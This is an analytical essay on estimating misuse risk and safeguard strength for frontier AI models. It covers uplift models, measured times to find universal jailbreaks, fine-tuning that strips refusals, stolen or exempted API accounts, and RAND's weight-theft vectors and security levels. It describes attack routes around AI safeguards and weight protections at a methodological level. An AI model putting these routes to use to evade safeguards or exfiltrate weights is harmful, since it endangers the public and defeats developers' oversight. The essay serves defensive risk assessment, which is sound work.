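| Length of attempt | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 60 days | 0.2% | 3% | 1% |

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, five of each length, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is 15 without the assistant, 200 with an unprotected assistant and 65 with a protected one. The safeguards reduce the uplift from 185 deaths a year to 50. The developer has to compare the remaining uplift with the highest risk it is willing to accept.

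At least one version of the paper has p_pre instead of p_none in the formula for R(none). This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines p_none as the probability of success when no assistant is available. With p_pre, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards only make an attempt slower. The figures above would give an uplift of 65 − 200 = −135, which would mean that releasing the assistant saves 135 lives a year.

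Even with the right curve, the model can produce a negative uplift, because it assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order however hard the safeguards make this. If evading the safeguards takes so long that a novice makes almost no progress, p_post falls below p_none. A real novice would give up on the assistant and continue without it. An analyst can correct for this by using the higher of the two probabilities, which is the usual rule for an OR node.

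Clymer and colleagues admit some of their assumptions are false, but believe a developer can make all of them conservative. They also call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The uncertainty about a and D matters a lot, because doubling either doubles the uplift, and red-teaming provides no information about them.

The model is more convincing as a way of estimating how quickly a developer must respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that kept a promise to respond within one month would act in time. They concede that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

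### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains some of the most useful measurements, because the same institute tested models from several companies. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

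The time needed to break safeguards had increased, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second's. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

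Xander Davies, whose team at the institute runs these tests, called the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) explained that it varies greatly even for a single model. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer therefore needs a separate leaf value for each kind of misuse. An analyst who used the five-hour figure for help with cyberattacks could overestimate the time by a factor of 30.

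The institute's testers may also know much more than an outsider. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with no guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. An outsider without any of this would probably need more time than the testers did, so the institute's figures are cautious estimates for most adversaries, but not for one with help from inside the company.

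Anthropic recorded longer times in a public challenge with an early version of its classifiers. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each.

The participants' jailbreaks weren't universal in Clymer and colleagues' strict sense of a procedure that automatically works for any question. Even after participants had answered seven questions, the eighth took at least three hours of active effort. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, which a real adversary would not have. In the uplift model, E(r) therefore continues to rise after the first success, and a novice who needs dozens of answers would have to repeat part of the effort for each one.

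On one question, the jailbroken answers also contained less detail than those of a model without safeguards, scoring 5.1 on average against 8.6. Anthropic acknowledges that this gap is probably largely because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. The scores are therefore weak evidence that jailbreaking itself makes a model less useful.

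A bigger limitation is that Anthropic didn't release the system it had tested. The classifiers it put into production were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic compared a later version with an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The later version blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, and the earlier system blocked 93.1%. But people had already found these attacks, and anyone trying to get past the new classifiers would try different ones.

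In 2026, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that these included tasks in which the model acts over many steps instead of answering one question. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI has since changed, and an analyst shouldn't assume that finding a jailbreak would now take longer.

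Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did better in a public bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, though they did find two jailbreaks that worked only for a particular task. This is strong evidence against easy jailbreaks but weaker evidence against difficult ones, because the 1,000 hours are a total across all participants. If 100 people each spent ten hours, for example, nobody spent as long as the four successful participants in the earlier challenge needed.

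Anthropic also attacked Fable 5 with an automated program that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. The program succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks, and that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. According to Fable 5's system card, the model's classifiers hand the cyber requests they detect to Opus 4.8. An adversary who can't break Fable 5's safeguards can therefore still try to get help from the weaker model.

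Soon after the release, a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic said some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. If Anthropic is right, the claimed bypass doesn't matter for the leaf value. But the company was judging its own product, and outsiders would need to see the outputs to check.

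Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure as people automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI uses automation for defence, and spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks, according to its GPT-5.6 system card. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, this would cost more than 20 times the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice. However, an attacker's cost could be much lower, because an attacker can stop after finding one jailbreak, while OpenAI was trying to find as many as possible.

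Some developers report refusal rates instead of effort. On OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate can't serve as a leaf value without an assumption about how many times an adversary can try. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards could stop an account that kept trying. To estimate effort from the refusal rate, OpenAI would have to measure how many attempts an account can make before it loses access.

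### Shortening the life of a jailbreak

Experts do find jailbreaks, so developers also try to discover and fix them before many people can use them. Anthropic set out such a plan in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides its measures into a deployment standard, which covers misuse through Anthropic's own services, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic introduced the measures as a precaution because it had not established whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

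Anthropic's deployment standard is meant to guard against individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This adversary is stronger than the novice described by Clymer and colleagues, so a safety argument based on the novice's evasion times could overstate how well the safeguards work.

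Classifiers are the main barrier to misuse through the API. Anthropic's classifiers are language models that can block an answer while Claude is producing it. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited requests, clearly acceptable requests, and acceptable requests on subjects related to the prohibited ones. At launch they covered only biological weapons.

Other models review conversations afterwards. This offline monitoring can't block a harmful answer that the user has already received, but it can be more accurate, because no user is waiting and Anthropic can spend more computing power on each conversation. It can also reveal a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

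Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, depending on their quality. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a good jailbreak, the highest reward works out to $520 an hour. The size of the reward matters because the finder could sell the jailbreak to somebody else. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical case has almost $30,000 and could outbid Anthropic's highest reward, but only by spending nearly all that money. The developer in that case deals with this by buying jailbreaks itself when they become cheap enough for a novice.

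Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations, then train its classifiers on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of difficult biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that attacks exposing more fundamental weaknesses would take weeks or months to fix.

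Anthropic forecast that, with these measures in place, a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. How much this would protect against misuse depends on how the adversary uses the model. Someone who needs to discuss each day's laboratory results with Claude would be without help most of the time. But someone who can save all their questions for one day only has to wait until a jailbreak is available, which would take five days on average if one were available at random on one day in five.

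Anthropic assumed that its adversaries would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and its experts agreed that most of the risk comes from such long projects. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out alone, and that it was less sure of its safeguards in that case.

Quick patching also has less effect on private jailbreaks, because an adversary who finds one won't report it to the bounty programme or post it on a public forum. Offline monitoring might still detect it, and somebody else might find and report the same weakness. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a threat actor would find a jailbreak well before everyone else who is looking. That assumption is reasonable for a person with a basic science degree, but less so for a group that includes professional jailbreakers.

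### Fine-tuning access as a separate branch

Zhan and colleagues showed, by attacking a closed model, that a customer can fine-tune away the refusals without finding a jailbreak. The time it takes to find a jailbreak therefore does not measure how hard this route is.

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard requires red-teaming to show that realistic adversaries are very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. A footnote adds that these tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the developer releases the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access. Anthropic thus treats unmoderated fine-tuning access as comparable to releasing the weights, at least for this test.

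The comparison isn't exact, because a fine-tuned model can stay on the developer's servers. The developer can then still inspect requests and answers, close the account and delete the model. If the classifiers also run on fine-tuned models, a customer who has removed the refusals still has to get past the classifiers.

Moderation adds more steps. Anthropic's more basic ASL-2 standard requires it to filter harmful material out of the customer's training data and to test automatically whether the finished model is still harmless. It makes a small number of exceptions, which it negotiates case by case, for extremely low-risk uses that involve company personnel. An adversary without such an exception has to complete all the steps under an AND node:

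- get harmful training data past the filter
- get the trained model past the automatic test
- get requests and answers past any classifiers that still apply

To find the value of this branch, the developer has to give testers the same fine-tuning access as customers and measure how long they take to complete all three steps. Suppose testers need 50 hours to find a jailbreak with prompts alone, but only eight hours to remove the refusals and get past the remaining checks. The API route takes eight hours for an adversary who can buy fine-tuning access. Making jailbreaks twice as hard wouldn't change this, but the figure could return to 50 hours if the developer let only vetted customers fine-tune its models.

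The AI Security Institute also warns that fine-tuning APIs can create weaknesses that are hard to mitigate. Anthropic says it will reconsider its safeguards before offering a significantly new form of access, such as fine-tuning. This is sensible because offering fine-tuning adds a branch to the attack tree even if nothing else about the model changes.

### Accounts with fewer safeguards

Classifiers that block help with weapons also block some legitimate work, so developers exempt some customers. A virologist may need answers that look dangerous, and a security team may need to analyse an attack on its own network. In July 2026, thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that users could apply for exemptions from that model's cyber restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. He was surprised that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had apparently used the ordinary version of Claude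 to respond to an attack on its systems instead of applying for an exemption. OpenAI likewise reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.

Anthropic checks that applicants for ASL-3 exemptions are legitimate organisations, have basic security measures and have followed the usage policy. An exemption applies to only some of the classifiers' actions. Anthropic continues to monitor the account and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

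An adversary who gains access to such an account does not have to defeat those classifiers. They might deceive Anthropic into approving them, or steal an exempted customer's API key, the secret code that identifies the customer's software to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic considers both unlikely because of its vetting, its monitoring and the security requirements it sets for these customers. It also pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and markets that sell them, particularly keys from exempted organisations.

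These are reasons to think the route is difficult, but they don't measure how difficult. Part of the difficulty depends on the customers' security, and an adversary can target the customer with the weakest security. If each of 100 exempted customers independently had a 1% chance per year of losing a key, the chance that at least one would lose a key in a given year would be 63%. The thief would also have to find out what the key allowed and get enough answers before anybody noticed. A developer can reduce the risk by exempting fewer customers, limiting each exemption to what the customer needs, or detecting unusual use sooner.

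The separate test of account bans measures how long it takes to open a new ordinary account, so it doesn't cover exempted accounts. A developer could also pay a red team to apply for exemptions under false identities, and have testers use an exempted account to find out how soon monitoring catches them. Neither test requires skill at jailbreaking, so the developer would need to hire different people for them.

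Developers can also make safeguards stricter for particular accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model to behave differently towards users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This helps against people who keep trying to break the safeguards, but it can distort a test. If OpenAI's systems flag the testers' accounts after a day of suspicious requests, the testers spend the rest of their time attacking a stricter system. An adversary who already has a jailbreak and a clean account would never face that system, so the test would overestimate how long that adversary needs to get past the safeguards.

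Someone who works for an exempted customer can ask harmful questions through their employer's account without finding a jailbreak, deceiving the developer or stealing a key. The developer's background checks on its own staff don't cover them. Unless the customer has good controls of its own, the main remaining barrier is the developer's monitoring of the account, which has to distinguish harmful questions from the sensitive work that the exemption allows.

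## Routes to the weights: outside theft and insiders

A developer can pay people to attack its API and record how long they take. It can also hire penetration testers to break into its networks, but they can't threaten an employee's family or spend a billion dollars on one job. Estimates of how hard it is to steal a model's weights therefore depend mostly on expert judgement. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a detailed set of these estimates. It lists 38 attack vectors, which are methods that give an attacker the weights or bring the attacker closer to them, and rates each one for five grades of attacker.

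### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades each operation rather than the organisation behind it. If a skilled hacking group attacks thousands of companies at random, that operation falls into one of the two lowest grades, but if the same group spends months on a single target, the operation is graded OC3.

| Grade | Who takes part | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited professional expertise in security | several days | $1,000 |
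| OC2 | one broadly capable security professional | several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | several years | $1 billion |

The OC3 budget and timeframe apply to the ten professionals. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has far fewer resources and less expertise but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust defences against them cost about the same, although the defences overlap only partly.

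RAND interviewed 32 experts to score the vectors. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six worked on national security for governments, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, commented on revised versions and met in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave opinions without numbers, so the final scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred rather than strict averages. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

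A score of 1 means that an attack has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor (a zero-day) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
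| Finding a less secure copy of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts agreed more about the three lower grades of attacker than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence (which includes bribery and planted employees). The scores for recruiting or planting an insider are therefore among the least certain in the table, although the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

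### Why a score is not the chance of theft

Each score rates one operation against an average technology company that has only basic, widely available protections. The operation succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several steps remain. A crime syndicate's score of 5 for social engineering therefore means that it would very probably trick somebody in a way that helps with the theft. The score doesn't measure how often the syndicate would obtain the weights.

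Multiplying the scores along a chain of steps doesn't give the chance of theft either. Suppose a lone professional hacker (OC2) tricks an employee into revealing a password, which has a 60–80% chance of success, and then uses it to gain wider access, which has a 40–60% chance. Multiplying gives 24–48%, but this counts the first step twice, because the second score already allows for whether the attacker can carry out any earlier attacks it requires. The calculation also assumes a weakly protected victim. The figures should be lower for a developer with stronger defences, but RAND doesn't provide them.

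Each score covers only one operation, so repeated attacks raise the overall risk. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4-level operations a year, though most of these would have targets other than AI companies.

RAND also describes the attacker in two ways. The note below its table refers to an arbitrary member of the grade, while the accompanying explanation refers to the member most capable of that particular attack. The difference matters most for OC3. If the scores describe the most capable member, the OC3 column combines a syndicate's ability to find zero-days with an employee's access to the building, and perhaps no real attacker has both. An analyst can use the column to decide what a developer must defend against to keep out everyone in OC3, but would need a separate column for a particular terrorist group to judge whether that group could succeed.

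Costs would be a poor substitute for the scores, at least when the attacker is a state. RAND (2024) points out that an analyst might price an attack at the $500,000 needed to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser, but a state that already has this tool can reuse it for much less. The tool may also remain usable for a long time, since an earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. If an analyst assigned the full price to every operation in an attack tree, states would look easier to deter than they are.

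### From scores to security levels

RAND uses the scores to decide which defences each of its five security levels should include. A defence against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Amateurs score 3 for social engineering, so defences against it begin at SL1. The two lowest grades of attacker score 1 for bribery and OC3 scores 4, so defences against it begin at SL3. By the same rule, defences against planted employees begin at SL4 and defences against a military takeover begin at SL5.

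This is a form of weakest-path reasoning. A developer that wants to withstand OC3 has to deal with every vector feasible for OC3. RAND gives the example of a company that has comprehensive security but has left a less secure copy of its weights somewhere, so an attacker can take that copy and bypass the other defenses.

Counting the scores above 1 in RAND's table shows how quickly the task grows:

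| Level | Attackers it must withstand | Feasible vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | 10 |
| SL2 | OC2 | 15 |
| SL3 | OC3 | 29 |
| SL4 | OC4 | 37 |
| SL5 | OC5 | 38 |

The largest increase comes at SL3, where 14 vectors become feasible, including bribery, extortion and wiretaps. RAND says eight vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table lists nine. Eight become feasible at OC4, and the ninth is military takeover.

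The cut-off between scores of 1 and 2 favours the defender, because a vector with a score of 1 could have a chance of success as high as 20%. Nine vectors have that score for OC3. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, an attacker who tried all nine would have a 37% chance of making progress with at least one. The real figure is probably much lower, since a criminal gang would not attempt a vector such as a military takeover, but a defender can't work it out from the scores. RAND used judgement as well as the rule, adjusting the levels with its experts to account for how defences interact and where a developer needs several layers.

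The resulting levels are cumulative:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs. The developer encrypts its weights where it can, requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and relies on commercial security products.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The developer keeps weights only on servers, tracks copies of them and guards its data centres.
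- SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, sensitive actions require approval from more than one person, and an attacker has to get through two independent layers of security.
- SL4 can probably stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and there are four independent layers.
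- SL5 might stop most of the operations to which the strongest states give top priority. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in use, behind eight independent layers.

The number of layers rises because stronger attackers can get through more of them. An attacker with two zero-days might defeat two layers of software, but one with 50 could defeat many more. RAND therefore recommends building the most important protections into hardware from SL4 onwards.

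RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5.

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The omission is consistent with the scores, because an OC2 outsider probably can't bribe an employee, but an employee could decide to take the weights without being bribed. A developer that reaches SL2 can therefore claim that its weights are reasonably safe from opportunistic hackers, but not that they are safe from its own staff.

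### Copying a model through its API

Two of RAND's vectors require no access to the stored weights. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and works out the weights from the answers, since every answer depends on them. In model distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a new model that imitates the original. RAND treats both as theft because it covers copying and mimicking a model's weights as well as taking the files.

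Researchers have used ordinary API access to extract part of several OpenAI models, namely the embedding matrices, which are tables of numbers linking pieces of text to the model's internal calculations. Whether anyone could recover a whole frontier model is much less certain, and RAND's experts gave answers from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND compares the problem to COMP-128-1, an algorithm that mobile phones used to prove their identity to the network. Its designers meant to keep the secret key hidden, but attackers could recover it by running the algorithm repeatedly. Language models were not designed with comparable protection, though they contain vastly more numbers to recover.

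Extraction has a score of 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Distillation has the same scores except for a 2 at OC3. RAND expected that the difficulty of both could change very quickly, so a developer should check these 2024 scores against newer attacks before using them as current leaf values.

Both attacks need many answers. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many queries a user can make with the same credentials. An attacker can respond by opening many accounts, so the time it takes to replace a banned account, which Clymer and colleagues measure for jailbreaks, also matters for theft. RAND also describes a mixed attack, in which somebody steals an employee's credentials and resets the counter that limits a customer's queries. Testing only the API safeguards or only the weight storage would miss this attack.

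If the API safeguards block questions about weapons, an adversary who wants a copy of the model for a harmful purpose gets no answers on that subject to train it on. The copy might still learn general scientific skills, but to teach it the blocked knowledge, the adversary would first need a jailbreak that keeps working through a long series of questions. Jailbreaking and distillation therefore belong under an AND node. Once the copy is trained, however, the developer can't remove what it learned by patching the jailbreak.

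### What ASL-3 security covers

Anthropic turned such a list of attacks into a promise in its ASL-3 Security Standard. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, required measures that would make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy also named the attackers, as Anthropic explained in its May 2025 account of the standard.

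The attackers in scope under Anthropic's policy included hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. State programmes that used broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic were also in scope. The policy excluded states that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks out of zero-days. Anthropic excluded these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

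This list looks similar to RAND's OC3, which also includes syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, but insiders are treated differently in the two. Because the two organisations define their groups differently, meeting ASL-3 doesn't establish that a company has reached SL3.

Anthropic considered six ways to attack its systems. Arranged as an attack tree, they look like this:

- Steal the weights
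  - Get in
    - Compromise an employee's device
    - Compromise a supplier
    - Break into an office or coerce an employee
    - Compromise cloud servers
  - Gain wider access
  - Get the weights out

An outside attacker can choose any of the four ways in but has to complete all three stages. An employee without access to the weights is already inside, so they need to complete only the last two. Someone authorised to use the weights starts at the final stage.

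Two of Anthropic's measures target the stages that insiders can't skip. The first is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Stealing one person's password is therefore not enough, because the thief also needs the key and has to persuade the second person that the request is genuine. The protection is weaker if approvers accept plausible reasons without checking them, or if two employees collude.

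Emergency access can undo this protection. Experts told RAND that even at organisations with several layers of security, some people in technical operations or the legal department can get all the encryption keys in an emergency. An attacker who compromises one of these people avoids most of the other defences. In May 2025, Anthropic said its next steps included reducing exceptions to its own controls and ways of bypassing them.

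The other measure limits how fast data can leave. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit gives the developer time to notice a theft and stop it. If the weights take up two terabytes, sending them out would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and about six months at 1 megabit per second. The limit applies however the thief got in, so it makes every theft over the network harder, much as a locked room would make every attack on Schneier's safe harder.

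Anthropic called its limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls, and said it expected them to become low enough over time. Some of RAND's experts considered the idea an extremely useful protection that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would cause serious disruption. Such limits offer no protection if somebody carries a storage device out of the building, and little if the stolen item is small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can reveal some of a developer's research insights in a short conversation. A thief who learned those insights would still have to pay to train a model.

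These two measures were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on employees' devices and required extra reviews of some changes to the code that protects the weights. In October 2024 it had described plans to plant fake model weights that would expose anyone who opened them, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). By May 2025, 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks, just above the lower end of the 5–10% it had expected to need.

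### Which insiders count

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard divided insider risk by people's access to systems that process model weights. "Basic" insider risk came from people with no permanent or temporary access, and "sophisticated" insider risk came from people who had permanent access or could request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the category depends on access, regardless of skill. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk and put sophisticated insider risk out of scope.

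That exclusion dates from 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, but it put out of scope a researcher who had access to the weights and stole them out of anger, whom the earlier wording had not explicitly excluded.

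The more people who could request access, the more this weakened the promise. The footnote gave no number and did not define "systems that process model weights". Every server that runs the model processes the weights in some sense, so a broad reading could exclude a large share of the technical staff. If each excluded person independently had a 0.5% chance per year of stealing the weights or having their access stolen, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 10% with 20 such people and about 92% with 500.

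RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to a company's weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model through a restricted interface without being able to copy it.

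Two-party control does little to shrink the excluded group. It replaces permanent access with temporary access on request, which leaves fewer opportunities for theft. But the footnote counts anyone who can request access as a sophisticated insider, whether or not they have requested it. For the promise to cover more employees, Anthropic would have to make fewer of them eligible to request access.

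#### Hacking an insider

The main objection to the amendment builds on AI Lab Watch's point that outsiders can hack an insider. The objection is especially strong because Anthropic still promised to withstand criminal hackers and corporate spies. If a crime syndicate takes over the laptop of an employee who can request access to the weights, the syndicate can make the same requests, so a developer that can't stop the employee may not be able to stop the syndicate either.

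In one such attack, on the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. The attackers recorded what the employee typed and used the stolen password to reach sensitive company material. RAND says in its advice for SL3 that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who impersonate them or take over their devices.

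A hacker still faces obstacles that a real employee doesn't. The employee has the physical security key, can invent a convincing reason for a request, and may know the person who approves it. The hacker has to get malicious software past the controls on the laptop and then imitate the employee without attracting attention. A developer can therefore protect the weights from hackers without protecting them from trusted staff. A developer that relies on this difference needs to test it, for example by giving a red team control of an eligible employee's laptop and seeing how far the team gets.

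The ASL-3 text does not make clear whether the standard covered a criminal group that bribed a sophisticated insider. Criminal groups were in scope, but sophisticated insiders were not. RAND gives OC3 a score of 4 for bribing employees and the same score for extortion, which means a 60–80% chance of useful progress against an average company. If the exclusion applied to bribed insiders, the commitment to withstand criminal groups did not cover one of their more promising methods.

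People on Anthropic's side have defended the exclusion by arguing that security against people with authorised access is hard to achieve and that the company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted, so another public commitment would add relatively little. They also argued that, at the model's level of capability, the main danger came from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that keeping out opportunistic attackers would contain most of that danger.

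The second argument is reasonable for a small group with no contacts inside the company, but it is less reassuring about the employee. Anthropic excluded states partly because it expected the model to add little to their abilities, and nobody can assume the same of a disgruntled engineer. The argument also depends on where the weights go after the theft, since the thief might pass them on.

#### Staff at cloud companies

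Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at its own providers. The post concludes that Anthropic probably could not withstand them and was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

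Anthropic's side replied that the May 2025 amendment had already put this threat out of scope. On this reading, an insider is anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. The critics thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors. The policy's separate requirements for suppliers and for models running on a partner's computers support the critics' reading.

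Anthropic's side later narrowed its position. It treated the promise as covering people at a partner company who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and it believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The remaining disagreement was about people with authorised access, and how many of a provider's managers and technicians had it. If authorisation alone makes somebody an insider, a developer's promise covers fewer people every time it authorises another person at a partner company.

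Few people in this dispute thought a large cloud company was likely to steal from its customer, because doing so would risk criminal charges and enormous damage to its business. The weakness matters more if a third party exploits it. The attackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network. RAND's SL3 therefore calls for suppliers' security to match the developer's own.

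Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, records of access, and approval before anyone deploys a model. To assign a value to the cloud branch, an analyst would need to know how well each partner had implemented these controls.

### From promises to levels reached

Nearly all of this concerns what a developer intends to withstand, and it can fall short of its own standard. Under ASL-3, Anthropic itself evaluated whether its measures were sufficient. It had outsiders audit the design of its controls, used penetration testers to look for weaknesses, and held several general security certifications. These are useful evidence that a company follows good practice, but they don't measure how likely a crime syndicate is to get the weights.

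In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version of the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has deployed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, says that the company abandoned many earlier commitments and moved towards aspirational goals. A writer who cites the ASL-3 list of attackers in a later safety argument should therefore check whether Anthropic still promises to withstand those attackers.

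Risk Reports could be more informative than a list of controls if they estimate how likely theft is and who could carry it out. Their value also depends on who checks them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer with access to confidential details could assess what outsiders can only guess at, such as how many people can request the weights.

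Researchers are still working on designs for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities built to run trained models and protect them from the most advanced states. Their systems would consist of strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connections to the outside world and software they can't freely change. These facilities would still have to send answers to users, so they would also need protection against extraction and distillation.

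## Stolen copies passed on, and models from other developers

Anthropic excluded states that target the company from its ASL-3 promise because it expected the model to add little to what they can already do. That is a reason not to worry much about a state's own use of a stolen model, but the weights might not stay with the state. AI Lab Watch points out that sophisticated thieves could sell the weights, publish them, or store them so badly that somebody else steals them, and complains that the companies avoid discussing this. A novice who could never break into a data centre might then download the model.

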